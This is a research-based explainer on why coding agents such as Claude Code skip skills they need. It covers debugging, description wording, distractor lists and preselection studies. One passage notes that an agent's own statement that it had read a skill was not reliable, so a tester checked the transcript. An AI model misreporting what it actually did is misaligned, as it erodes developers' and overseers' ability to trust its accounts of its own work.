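A developer can narrow down the cause by checking whether the skill loaded, whether its description is in the list, and whether the agent made a call to open it.

| What the developer finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Typing the skill's name as a command does nothing | Claude Code did not load the skill, for instance because its name contains a forbidden character |
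| The command works, but the skill is not in the list | A setting reserves the skill for the user |
| The skill is in the list without its description | Claude Code removed the description to save space, or a setting hides it |
| The description is in the list, but the agent made no call | The model passed over the skill |
| The agent made the call | The agent opened the skill, and any problem came later |

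Claude Code does not load skills stored in a subfolder until the agent reads or edits a file there, so if the header skill belongs to one part of a large project, its description may arrive only after the agent has started on the code.

Anthropic suggests asking the agent "What skills are available?" A correct answer shows that a skill's name is in the list, but does not prove that the model has its description, because names stay even when descriptions are cut. Starting Claude Code with `--debug` is more informative. This logs a warning if the list exceeded its limit, and an error if Claude Code could not parse a skill file's header. After such an error, the skill lacks its author's description, although the user can still call it by name. The `/context` command shows how much space the list takes up after any cuts.

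For the last check, the session transcript is better evidence than the agent's own account. *How do you know Claude Code actually loaded your skill?* (rulestack, 2026) looked for the call in the transcript because an agent's statement that it had read a skill was not reliable enough.

Claude Code also has a command, /skill-doctor, that covers many sessions together. Since version 2.1.252, it has reported how much context each skill takes up and how often it is used, and it flags listed skills that have never been invoked. It leaves out the skills that come with Claude Code and those that an organisation installs for all its users. */skill-doctor* (rulestack, 2026) describes a September run that listed 40 skills, which took up 3,060 tokens on every turn, or about 77 each.

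The command is meant to help users decide which skills to turn off, and it doesn't explain why a skill goes unused. The skill may be irrelevant to the user's work, it may have lost its description, or the model may have seen the description and not chosen the skill. Before deleting it, a developer can double the list's limit to 2% of the window, confirm that the description is back, and repeat the same request several times in new sessions. If the agent now opens the skill, lack of space was probably the cause. Turning off other skills would also bring the description back, but the test would be less clear because the model would also have fewer alternatives.

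## Why does an agent pass over a skill it can see?

An agent may start work without opening a skill even when the skill's name and description are in its context. It has to decide from a line or two whether a procedure it hasn't read would work better than what it can already do. The header skill's description, for example, covers only reading and storing request headers, which a strong model can do unaided. The details that might make the skill worth loading, such as a rule for a header that arrives twice, are in the unread body.

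### What changes when the model sees the whole skill

Han and colleagues tested how much depends on this decision by running each task twice in Codex with the same model. In one run, the agent saw the usual name, description and file path. In the other, they put the skill's full text into the agent's initial instructions. Models that rarely opened skills gained most from having the full text, and models that nearly always opened them gained almost nothing.

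The full text also raised the Trigger score, but that increase is hard to interpret because an agent that already has the text doesn't need to open the file. On tasks where the agent used the skill both times, the Skill-Use scores were about the same, so agents followed a skill about equally well whether they were given its text or opened the file themselves. Most of the gain came from runs in which the agent would otherwise have worked without the skill.

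### Names that give little away

The skills that gained most from this treatment had abstract names, such as "tdd" (test-driven development), "moltbook-validator" and "structured-autonomy-plan". Skills with descriptive keywords in their names gained little, and some did worse with the full text. Han and colleagues conclude that agents tend to miss skills with abstract names.

The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers ranked skills by their gain in Skill-Use score and did not rename any. Skills with abstract names might also have vaguer descriptions or cover less familiar work. Keywords aren't the whole explanation. Models differed most on the skills that agents opened least often, so some models made a connection from the same few words that others missed.

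Abstract names may be a bigger problem outside the benchmark, because Han and colleagues preferred specific names like "postgres-migration-patterns" to short generic ones when they chose which GitHub skills to download.

Lee and colleagues plan to vary names and descriptions separately. They will use four levels of detail for each and try all 16 combinations, with 40 trials per combination for each model and harness. The results should show whether a good description can make up for a poor name.

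### Missing and weak descriptions

Many public skills give the model even less information. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li et al., 2026) examined 55,315 skills from public GitHub repositories and found that 26.4% had no description and 44.1% had either no description or one of fewer than 20 tokens. The header skill's description, which is already short, has 22 words. These figures count abandoned experiments the same as popular skills, so missing or very short descriptions may well be less common among the skills people install.

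The researchers then tested whether they could shorten the descriptions of 600 skills in Claude Code without affecting when the agent opens each skill. Where a skill had little or no description, they first generated one from its body. An automated search removed every clause that a simulated selector did not need. They then sent requests to Claude Code to check whether the shorter descriptions still worked.

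| Result in Claude Code | Skills |
|---|---|
| The short description worked for every request that had worked with the original | 252 |
| It worked after the researchers restored some of the deleted text | 245 |
| It still failed, so they kept the original | 39 |
| The agent never opened the skill, even with the original description | 64 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the 64 skills in the last row are obsolete because models can now do the work without them. Poor descriptions could explain some of these cases just as well. Of the 600 skills, 429 had no description or one of at most 40 tokens.

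The two middle rows add up to 284 skills, more than half of the 536 that the agent opened at all. This suggests that agents are sensitive to small changes in wording, although some of the failures were probably due to chance, because the researchers kept only requests that had worked with the original description. If an agent opens a skill in 80% of runs, three requests that each worked once will all work again only 51% of the time, even with an identical description. Lee and colleagues point out that the study did not report repeated trials under identical conditions, so the effect of the wording remains uncertain.

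### What the description leaves out

Even a clear description may omit what sets a skill apart. In *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects search systems that pick from a library of about 80,000 skills. They counted how often a system ranked a right skill first, using 75 tasks for which experts had identified the right skills. Three standard systems did so for 56 to 68% of tasks when they had access to the skills' bodies. With only names and descriptions, the figure fell to 19 to 25%, a drop of 37 to 44 percentage points.

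Access to a skill's body improved accuracy even when the skill's description was long. It raised accuracy by 27 points among the quarter of skills with the shortest descriptions and by 32 points among the quarter with the longest.

Better descriptions did help. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write a new description of each correct skill after reading the skill but not the task. The table shows how often three systems then ranked a correct skill first. The researchers trained one of these systems, SkillRouter, to rank skills.

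| System | Original description | Rewritten description | Original description and body |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRouter | 27.3% | 52.7% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3, small models | 26.7% | 56.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3, large models | 24.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |

The rewritten descriptions had an advantage they would not have in practice, because the wrong skills in the library kept their old descriptions. Whether a description works well also depends partly on the model that reads it. The researchers had trained one search model on ordinary names and descriptions, and its score fell from 51.3% to 32.0% when it received the rewritten ones.

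These results show that much of what identifies a skill as the right one is in its body, which an agent reads only after deciding to open the skill. They are weak evidence of how often an agent would skip the header skill, because the systems rank texts by how well they fit a request, without having to decide in the middle of a task whether a skill is worth opening. Choosing among 80,000 skills also takes finer distinctions than choosing among four.

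### Descriptions written as orders

The guide *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) repeats the specification's advice to state both what a skill does and when to use it. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* also advises skill authors to address the agent directly ("Use this skill when...") and to be "pushy" by listing situations in which the user never names the subject. For instance, the description of a spreadsheet skill should cover users who want to explore their data but don't mention "CSV".

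*skill-creator.md*, a copy of Anthropic's skill for writing skills, recommends pushy descriptions because Claude tends to "undertrigger" skills, leaving them unused when they would help. No measurements support this advice. Long lists of trigger phrases may not always be necessary. In one SkillReducer example, the search cut a marketing skill's description from 87 tokens to 32 by dropping such a list, because the simulated selector could infer when to use the skill from its features.

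In February 2026, Ivan Seleznov tested more forceful wording for skill descriptions in about 650 Claude Code trials, according to MCP Directory's *Why Your Claude Skill Won't Activate (2026)*. The trials covered three skills, three styles of description and four set-ups. The most forceful style named the skill's field, told the agent to "ALWAYS invoke this skill" for certain topics, and forbade it to do the work without the skill. With this wording and the plainest set-up, agents opened the skill in every trial. With a passive description and added hooks, they opened it in 37%.

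The 37% is far from typical, since the overall rate was 88.9%. Three styles, four set-ups, 18 requests and three repetitions make 648 trials, or 54 for each combination of style and set-up. If the 37% comes from one such combination, it represents 20 of 54 trials. That combination would then account for 34 of the 72 misses overall, or nearly half.

MCP Directory also reports that hooks reduced activation by 90% for passive descriptions. This may be a fall in the odds of activation, because a rate that fell by 90% to 37% would have started at an impossible 370%. If so, passive descriptions had an activation rate of about 85% without hooks, and forceful wording would have made a modest difference without hooks and a very large one with them.

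The test also covered only three skills, and it ran each request three times, which reveals less than running three different requests. The forceful style changed several things at once, so it's unclear which of them mattered. The ban on working without the skill may have had more effect than the word "ALWAYS", because it rules out what the agent would otherwise do. Forceful wording could also lead agents to open skills they don't need.

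Authors can test their skill descriptions. Agent Skills suggests running about 20 realistic requests three times each, where roughly half should trigger the skill. The most useful requests that shouldn't trigger it are near misses, such as a request to load a CSV file into a database when the skill analyses CSV files. By default, a request that should trigger the skill passes if the agent opens the skill in more than half of the runs. Three runs is a lenient test, because a request that leads the agent to open the skill only 40% of the time will still pass about 35% of the time.

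### Skills the model does not stop to consider

A good description has no effect if the model starts work without considering it. In *Measuring Claude Code Skill Activation With Sandboxed Evals*, Spence tested several set-ups of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, running each 22 times. By default, the agent opened the right skill in 12 runs. With a simple instruction, it did so in 13. When Spence told the agent to judge each skill before starting, it opened the right one in all 22.

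This result helps separate two failures that usually look the same in the record of a run: the model can't tell from the description that a skill is relevant, or it doesn't weigh the skill before starting. An instruction to judge every skill shouldn't have helped much with the first failure, so in most of the ten default runs that went wrong, the description was probably clear enough and the model hadn't weighed it. However, the instruction may also suggest that the user wants the model to use a skill, which could have raised the rate without improving the model's judgement.

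The same explanation may not hold for skills with less clear descriptions. Spence's test used skills that the agent could match to the request once it tried. A skill called "tdd" with no description would be hard to match even if the model considered it carefully.

### The same choice with tools

An agent faces a similar choice with ordinary tools. When asked for 17% of 2,340, it can call a calculator or work out 397.8 itself. If the calculator's full definition is in the context, it describes what the tool does and which arguments it takes, so less is hidden than with a skill. The agent still has to judge whether its own answer would be good enough.

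Research on tools also suggests that this choice affects the result. Lee and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Yagubyan tested six models on 19 tasks with simulated tools. Models that called the same tools in the same order from run to run were more likely to get the task right, but using the same arguments had no significant association with success. This doesn't prove that consistent tool choice leads to correct answers, since an easy task could produce both. Lee and colleagues point out that the study also doesn't show how consistently agents open skills. Opening a skill adds new instructions to the context, which can change every later decision.

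### Why models might decide this way

One explanation is that models skip skills when they think they can manage without them. Agent Skills says agents usually consult skills only for tasks they can't handle alone. In the guide's example, an agent asked only to read a PDF may leave a well-described PDF skill unopened because its basic tools are enough. The guide presents this as a general observation and does not report a test.

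The results suggest that weaker models open skills less often than stronger ones. In SKILL-USE, GPT-5.5 opened the skill in 97% of runs in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 32%. Spence saw a similar pattern in Anthropic's models. Haiku 4.5, a small model, opened almost no skills by default in an earlier test, while the larger Sonnet 4.5 opened them in about half of the runs. If models judged their own abilities well, the weaker ones should open skills more often, because they need more help. Models may still pass over skills because they are confident, but if so, their confidence doesn't track their ability well. A direct test would be to ask a model how likely it is to succeed without the skill, then compare its answers with whether it opened the skill and how well it did.

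A model's misplaced confidence can be reasonable given the information it has. For example, a skill might set a specific limit on how often each user can call a web service. If its description mentions only limiting requests, it appears to cover a task the model can already do. The description might work better if it mentioned what is unusual about the procedure, such as that it contains the company's own limits. This suggestion follows from the results on missing information, but it needs its own test.

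A second explanation is that training makes models favour familiar actions. Developers often train coding models by rewarding them for completing tasks, so a model that has succeeded many times by reading and editing code may go straight to those steps. Spence's remark that Claude "barrelled ahead with implementation" fits this account, but it doesn't explain what caused the behaviour.

Differences between harnesses offer some indirect support. An agent opens a skill in Codex by reading a file, which coding models do constantly, whereas Claude Code has a separate skill tool. This could be why three of the models in SKILL-USE opened skills at least twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.7 did better in Claude Code, which is made by the same developer. The two harnesses also differ in other ways, so a cleaner experiment would keep one harness and change only how an agent opens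 a skill.

Models may also have had little training with skills. Anthropic made the format public only in October 2025, so models trained before then could have seen few examples from outside the company. In *Learning by Doing*, newer small models opened skills at high rates, which is consistent with this explanation, although the skills in that study were unusually well matched to the tasks. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with examples of opening skills and one without, and compare how often each opens them.

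In their smart-contract study, Gao and colleagues (not the group behind SkillReducer) attribute the difference between models to their ability to follow instructions. They infer this from the contrast between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which differ in many other ways. The SKILL-USE results for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code are some evidence against this explanation, because GLM-5.1 followed the skills it opened as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did but opened far fewer. If a general ability to follow instructions explained both opening skills and following them, the two models should have differed more in how well they followed the skills they opened.

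### When skipping a skill is the right choice

An agent is sometimes right to leave a skill unopened. In SkillReducer, Gao and colleagues generated five tasks for each of the 600 skills and gave them to an agent running Qwen3.5. The average score was 0.684 without the skill and 0.722 with it. For about a fifth of the skills, the agent got full marks either way, so opening the skill could only add text and expense.

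The gain from skills varies widely around this average. In a separate comparison with 50 skills, the agent scored 0.559 without them and 0.939 with them, a gain ten times as large as the average. On the SkillsBench benchmark, however, it passed 86 of 87 tasks without any skills. An agent with the same invocation rate could therefore lose a lot with one set of skills and almost nothing with another.

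The benefit also depends on the model. The gap between results with and without skills was largest for Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the five models compared. A skill that a strong model can do without may still be necessary for a weaker one, so a developer who changes models may need to recheck which skills matter.

A developer can check whether a missed skill matters by running the task once without the skill and once with its full text in the context. If the results are equally good, the agent was probably right to skip it. But the comparison has to cover everything the user wanted. For example, a company may require its servers to keep both copies of a header that arrives twice. If the test sends each header only once, a server that discards the second copy will pass, and the skill will look unnecessary.

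## What happens when many other skills are listed?

The more irrelevant skills a list contains, the fewer of the relevant ones agents open. In one large experiment, agents opened 74% of the skills they needed when the list contained nothing else, and 27% when it also contained 1,000 irrelevant skills. They rarely opened a wrong skill. With the long list, they opened no skill in about half of the runs.

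### Adding irrelevant skills to the same tasks

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, took 82 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark. Each comes with instructions, files, a program that checks the result, and the skills the task calls for. Twenty-six tasks have one relevant skill, and the rest have two to seven. The researchers changed only the number of distractors, which are listed skills unrelated to the task. They drew the distractors at random from more than 20,000 skills on a public skill market and used the same ones for every model.

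Three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) did every task three times at each list length. The agent worked by sending commands to a Linux terminal. Its prompt always included the name, description and file path of every skill, so these results are not caused by harnesses cutting the list. The prompt also included the instruction "you MUST check if any skill matches the task BEFORE executing commands".

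| Distractors | Skill recall | Zero-load rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

A task counts as solved if at least one of a model's three runs passed the check.

The first 10 distractor skills lowered skill recall by about 5 percentage points, the next 90 by 15 and the next 900 by 26, so the first 10 had the largest effect per added skill. Recall fell sharply in all three models, most in GLM-5 (from 79.6% to 20.9%) and least in Kimi K2.5 (from 78.8% to 40.5%).

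Recall also fell on tasks that need only one skill, from 91.9% to 38.0%. On tasks with four or more relevant skills, it fell from 58.8% to 14.8%.

Agents rarely opened other skills in place of the relevant ones. With 1,000 distractors, they opened an irrelevant skill in about 7% of runs. In about 4%, they opened one that closely resembled a relevant skill they had missed, such as "pdf-reader" instead of "pdf". Some of these substitutes may have worked just as well, but there were far too few to explain the fall in recall.

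### How task success hides the problem

As more distractor skills are listed, task success falls later than recall, the share of relevant skills that agents open, because agents can often finish a task without the skill. With 100 distractors, GLM-5 opened 55.0% of the relevant skills, down from 79.6%, but it still solved 56.1% of the tasks, compared with 57.3% with no distractors.

The effect is even clearer for Claude Opus 4.6, one of three proprietary models that Liu and colleagues tested on 37 of the tasks.

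| Model | Recall, no distractors | Recall, 1,000 distractors | Solved, no distractors | Solved, 1,000 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.3% | 30.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 43.0% | 59.5% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% | 43.2% |

Opus 4.6 solved one fewer task, 23 instead of 24. A developer who looked only at the results would have no reason to suspect that the agent had stopped opening most of its skills. The researchers treat these 37 tasks as a consistency check on the main results. All six models have since had successors.

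The success rate looks less stable when compared with runs without skills. With no skills available, the three open models solved an average of 29% of the 82 tasks. The relevant skills therefore added about 22 points with no distractors, but only 9 points with 1,000. Agents lost 58% of the benefit, which is close to the 63% fall in recall. With 100 distractors, they kept about 90% of the benefit, so the success rate is most misleading for lists of moderate length.

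### Choosing skills without doing the task

One explanation is that the models could no longer find the right skills among so many. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the same models the same tasks and lists but asked them only to name up to five useful skills.

| Distractors | Relevant skills named when only choosing | Relevant skills opened while working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 73.6% |
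| 10 | 91.5% | 68.2% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 53.3% |
| 1,000 | 73.9% | 27.4% |

With 1,000 distractor skills listed, the models identified 73.9% of the relevant skills. GLM-5 identified 82.5% but opened 20.9%. The descriptions usually held enough information for the models to identify the right skills, but the agents left most of them unopened.

The models named a quarter fewer of the relevant skills with the longest list than with the shortest, so recognition did get harder. But most of the drop in use came from agents not opening skills that the models could name. For every 100 relevant skills the models could name, agents opened about 75 with no distractors and 37 with 1,000.

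The two numbers measure slightly different things. The prompt invited the model to name several skills, and naming one had no downside. An agent that opens a skill uses a step and fills its context with instructions it may not need, so it could reasonably be more selective. That may explain why agents opened only three-quarters of the relevant skills even with no distractors, but not why they became much more selective as the list grew.

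### Hiding the text of the other skills

A list of 1,000 skills adds a lot of text, so length alone might be the cause. Liu and colleagues tested this on ten of the tasks with the three open models. They kept all 1,000 distractors in the list but replaced their names, descriptions and file paths with placeholders of about the same length, leaving only the relevant skills readable.

| Condition (ten tasks) | Skill recall | Zero-load rate | Runs in which the agent opened every relevant skill |
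|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 73.5% | 5.6% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 distractors | 18.6% | 62.2% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 distractors with their text hidden | 63.9% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 distractors, agent told to plan its use of skills first | 44.6% | 15.7% | 25.8% |

Hiding the text of the other skills' descriptions restored most of the lost recall, although the context was about as long as before. Length alone therefore accounts for only a small part of the loss. The researchers attribute the rest to what they call semantic interference, in which the meaning of the other descriptions interferes with recall because each one looks like something the agent could plausibly do.

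The improvement may have another cause. When 1,000 distractors are replaced with placeholders, the skills the agent needs stand out because they are the only readable entries left.

A follow-up test suggests that this matters. The researchers hid one part of each distractor's entry at a time, with a single run per task and model:

| Hidden part of the distractors' entries | Skill recall |
|---|---|
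| Nothing | 18.3% |
| Names | 43.7% |
| File paths | 47.5% |
| Names and file paths | 51.7% |
| Descriptions | 63.3% |

Hiding the descriptions helped most, which fits the researchers' explanation. But hiding only the file paths more than doubled recall, even though every name and description was still readable. That change should have done little if the descriptions' meaning were the whole problem, but it also left the relevant skills as the only complete entries in the list. A cleaner experiment would leave a few dozen distractors complete as well, so that completeness alone no longer identified the relevant skills.

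### Choosing and working at the same time

The last row of the ten-task table comes from a different test, in which the researchers left the list intact and told the agent to plan which skills to use before starting. The standard prompt already required it to check for skills first, so the added instruction was a second, more specific reminder.

The reminder cut the zero-load rate, which is how often agents opened no skills at all, from 62.2% to 15.7%. That is lower than when the distractors' text was hidden, but agents still opened fewer than half of the relevant skills. In Spence's small test with Claude Code, an instruction to judge each skill before starting led the agent to open the right one every time, but judging each skill is much less practical when there are 1,000.

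Liu and colleagues then looked at the agent's first response, in which it was supposed to plan. These plans included 39.9% of the relevant skills. When the same models only had to choose skills for the same ten tasks, they found 70.6%. The models received almost the same text both times. The main difference was that the planning agent also had to start on the task. The researchers call this instruction interference, meaning that choosing skills and starting the work compete within one response.

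In one failed run, GLM-5 had to program a car's adaptive cruise control. It wrote that it would first load three skills, for control loops, vehicle motion and performance metrics, but it opened only the first. This is a rare case in which the record shows that the model recognised skills as relevant and still left them unopened. In another failed run, MiniMax M2.5 had to build an interactive chart. It wrote a detailed plan that mentioned no skills, and it never opened the skill for that kind of chart.

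The researchers suggest that both kinds of interference have the same cause. For an agent working on a task, each description is an instruction to open a skill if a certain situation comes up, so a list of 1,000 skills gives the agent 1,000 instructions to keep in mind as it works. A model that only has to choose a skill can simply compare the descriptions with the request. This is an interpretation of the agents' behavior, since the researchers did not examine the models' internal processing.

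This diagnosis depends on only ten tasks. Each main condition had about 90 runs and each single-part test about 30, with several runs on the same task, so differences of a few points mean little. Agents also seem less likely to open relevant skills on these tasks than on others. With 1,000 distractors, they opened 18.6% of those skills on the ten tasks, compared with 27.4% across all 82 tasks. The large differences, such as 18.6% against 63.9%, are probably real, but their sizes may differ on other tasks.

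### Picking a few skills in advance

If long lists interfere with work, a harness can shorten them through preselection, in which a separate step picks a few skills before the work starts. The agent sees only those skills and still has to decide whether to open them. Liu and colleagues compared three methods, each limited to five skills.

In the simplest method, a language model reads the whole list of skills and picks from it. In the second, a search system turns the task and each skill's name and description into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then returns the five closest matches. In the hybrid method, a language model writes several search queries for different parts of the task, the search system finds candidates for each query, and the model picks from them.

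With 1,000 distractors, the results on the 82 tasks were:

| Method | Skill recall | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Median delay before work starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preselection | 27.4% | 38.6% | 1,966,000 | None |
| Language model | 62.0% | 51.6% | 547,000 | 19 seconds |
| Search | 58.6% | 46.5% | 503,000 | Not measured |
| Hybrid | 67.1% | 52.8% | 554,000 | 41 seconds |

With the language model or the hybrid method, agents solved about as many tasks as they had with no distractors. They also used far fewer tokens than agents without preselection, because preselection processes the long list only once. Without it, the harness sends the full list with every call to the model. The list is about 36,000 tokens long and added nearly 1.5 million tokens to the average run, which implies about 40 calls.

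The delay matters little for these tasks, which took an average of 15 to 17 minutes, but it would be noticeable for a quick request. It also varied, and in one run out of ten the language model took more than 73 seconds and the hybrid method more than 93. The researchers measured the two methods at different times, so server load could explain some of the difference.

The more serious problem is that preselection can remove a skill the agent needs. The tasks have 2.52 relevant skills on average. With 1,000 distractors, the preselected lists contained 1.97 of them with the hybrid method, 1.85 with search and 1.78 with the language model. Between 22% and 29% of the relevant skills were therefore unavailable to the agent, even if it became obvious halfway through the task that one was needed. Which skills are missing seems to matter as well as how many, because agents given the language model's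 selections solved more tasks than agents given the search system's, despite having slightly fewer relevant skills.

Preselection doesn't help when the list is short. With ten distractors, agents solved 54.3% of the tasks without it and between 48.0% and 53.7% with it. With 100 distractors, having a language model preselect skills raised success from 49.4% to 54.9%. With 10,000, the list was too long for a language model to read in full, but agents still solved 50.4% of the tasks with the hybrid method, compared with 41.5% with search. The hybrid method's separate queries help because a single search based on the whole task can focus on one part of it and miss the others. Liu and colleagues recommend making preselection the default at around 100 skills.

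### Shorter lists in Claude Code

Most users have far fewer than 1,000 skills. In SKILL-USE, Han and colleagues tested more typical numbers in Claude Code. They listed 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, of which one was right for the task and the rest were chosen at random. Agents opened the right skill less often with 10 skills listed than with one, and the drop was largest for the weaker models. The rate changed little between 10 and 30 skills.

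Here too, the agent opened no skill in most of the failed runs. It opened a wrong skill in at most a few per cent of runs, mainly when that skill had a broad description, such as one for software architecture. The researchers think the drop comes from having to choose from a list at all, and that making the list longer does little further harm.

In Liu and colleagues' data, recall fell by 15 points between 10 and 100 distractors, which suggests that the harm resumes with longer lists. This is also compatible with the flat stretch between 10 and 30. If recall fell by the same amount each time the list doubled, it would fall by about 7 points between 10 and 30, which could be hard to see in curves for single models.

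Han and colleagues report that in the SKILL-USE test, all models mostly opened a skill when it was the only one listed. In the benchmark's main results for Claude Code, however, three models opened the right skill in only about a third of runs. These findings would be consistent if the main runs listed several skills. The low rates would then already include the effect of a longer list.

### Skills that resemble each other

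Random distractors are easy to rule out in principle. A real collection may have several skills for closely related jobs, and these cause a different kind of error.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on lists of 5 to 200 invented skills. The models had no task to carry out. They saw a request and had to answer with the name of the matching skill. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills, declined steadily beyond 30 and reached about 20% at 200. This formula fits the results well:

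accuracy = α / (1 + (N / κ)^γ)

N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a short list, κ is the list length at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply accuracy falls. For GPT-4o-mini, α is about 0.97, κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72. With 50 skills, (50 / 91.8)^1.72 is 0.35, so the predicted accuracy is 0.97 / 1.35, or 72%. With 100 skills it is 45%. The curve falls quite gradually with these values, although Li describes a sudden drop past a critical size.

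A second test showed that the similarity between skills matters more than the number of skills. With 20 clearly different skills, both models were right every time. Li then gave each skill a competitor with a similar description but a different function. For example, a skill that computes a sum might be listed with one that computes an average. With the list kept at the same total length, accuracy fell by 18 to 30%. With ten original skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

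Similarity may also explain most of the decline in the first test. Li's 200 skills came from 40 categories with five skills each, so longer lists contained more skills from the same category. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its skills would score about 61% with 50 skills, 39% with 100 and 20% with all 200. GPT-4o-mini scored only a little higher than this with 50 and 100 skills, and the same with 200.

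GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on lists of 60 to 120 skills rose from about 45% to more than 80% when the skills were sorted into groups and the model chose a group first, then a skill within it. GPT-4o improved from about 63% to 72%. Some errors in this test would have been harmless, because the groups contained near-synonyms like "Calculate Sum" and "Sum Numbers", only one of which counted as correct.

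Li also put instructions of up to about 300 tokens beside each skill's description and found no clear effect on accuracy. That agrees with the placeholder test by Liu and colleagues, where extra text did much less harm than extra skills that the model could mistake for the right one.

### How far newer models get

GPT-4o is an old model, and stronger models can handle much longer lists when they only have to choose a skill. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) added up to 50,000 real skills to the relevant ones. The models could list skills, search them and read their full text before answering, and they could answer that no skill applied.

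The researchers scored each answer with F1, which combines the share of relevant skills the model picked with the share of its picks that were relevant. A perfect answer scores 1. For each model, they recorded the list length at which F1 fell by 0.10 and did not recover, and the length at which the model almost stopped finding relevant skills, which usually meant that 80% of its answers contained none.

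| Model | Distractors at first lasting drop | Distractors at near-total failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | About 26 | About 6,400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 45 | About 35,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 55 | Not reached at 50,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 194 | Not reached at 50,000 |

A model can avoid reaching the second point and still often fail to find relevant skills. With 50,000 distractors, GPT-5.5 found no relevant skill in 60% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 40%. These rates and several others in the study are exact multiples of 10%, which suggests that the study used few requests, so the order of the models is more informative than the exact lengths.

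Zhu and colleagues also compared different kinds of distractors while keeping their number at 50:

| Model | F1 with unrelated distractors | F1 with very similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Developers may therefore gain more from removing near-duplicate skills than from removing the same number of unrelated ones. A company with three versions of a reporting skill, for example, could keep one and delete the others.

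### Why the studies disagree about how long is too long

In these studies, problems began with anywhere from ten to nearly 200 skills listed. Much of this variation comes from the tasks the studies used.

| Study | What the model had to do | Other skills in the list | First clear decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Carry out a task | Up to 29, random | By 10 skills |
| Liu and colleagues | Carry out a task | Up to 1,000, random | Between 10 and 100 distractors |
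| Li | Name one skill | Up to 199, many of them similar | About 30 skills |
| Zhu and colleagues | Name all relevant skills after searching and reading | Up to 50,000, real | 26 to 194 distractors, depending on the model |

The possible errors also depend on the task. Li's models had to choose a skill, so every miss was a wrong choice. Most misses by a working agent are runs in which it opens no skill, because it can continue without one. A test that requires a choice therefore shows whether a model can tell skills apart, but it probably overestimates how often an agent will open them.

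Zhu and colleagues tested agents that only had to choose skills and agents that also had to carry out tasks, though the results are not directly comparable. When agents carried out tasks, the list contained only five distractors, two unrelated and three similar. F1 for selecting skills fell from 98 to 78 out of 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 100 to 90 for Opus 4.7 and from 100 to 96 for GPT-5.5. When Gemini 3.1 Pro only had to choose, its F1 fell by half as much with about 45 distractors. The larger drop may be due to working on a task at the same time, the higher proportion of similar skills, or both.

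In the same test, distractor skills lowered the success rates of both Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. Zhu and colleagues picked tasks that agents rarely solve unaided. Opus 4.7 solved 18% of them without skills, 88% with only the relevant skills, and 80% when five distractors were added. For Kimi K2.6, adding five distractors lowered success from 66% to 54%.

Longer lists aren't always worse, because a growing collection can also gain useful skills. All four studies added only skills the task did not need. In *CaSKG* (2026), a system for finding skills in large collections, the collection grew from 200 to 2,000 skills, and agents saw only the skills the system retrieved. Agents running Qwen3.5 solved the most simulated household tasks with 500 skills, and those running MiniMax-M2.7 did so with 1,000. Up to those sizes, the added skills apparently helped more than they interfered.

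An agent may also open skills often for poor reasons. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of research on growing skill collections, describes a study in which agents opened skills at similar rates whether or not the right skill was present or needed. The models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues seem to have been more selective. Even with 1,000 distractors, 76% to 89% of the skills opened by the three open models were relevant.

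### Long lists of tools

Tools cause the same problem, often with more text. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a system at the payments company PayPal in which the definitions of more than 1,700 tools take up 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token context window. Providers can store the processed text between calls to save money, but the definitions still occupy the window. The number of tools is a poor guide to the amount of text. PayPal's definitions average about 80 tokens, while *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set-up in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 each.

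Models choose less accurately from longer tool lists. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models and found that accuracy fell by about 10 points when the list grew from 10 tools to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, dropped from 98.4% to 88.2%. *The 99% Success Paradox* reports a similar drop of 10 to 16 points when models saw 100 search results instead of 10, although the right one was almost always among them.

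*RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025), an earlier and often cited paper, found a much larger effect. Qwen-max had to choose a tool server for web searches. The model chose correctly 13.6% of the time when it saw all the descriptions, and 43.1% when a search system first picked the best match. In a separate stress test with up to 11,100 positions in the list, the model usually succeeded at positions below 30 and usually failed beyond about 100.

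These figures are weak evidence for how tool lists affect current agents. They come from one model and one kind of task, with 20 trials for each method. The prompts with "all" descriptions averaged only 2,134 tokens, enough for a few dozen short descriptions at most, so the 13.6% can't come from a choice among thousands. The paper is also unclear about whether the stress test used the search system.

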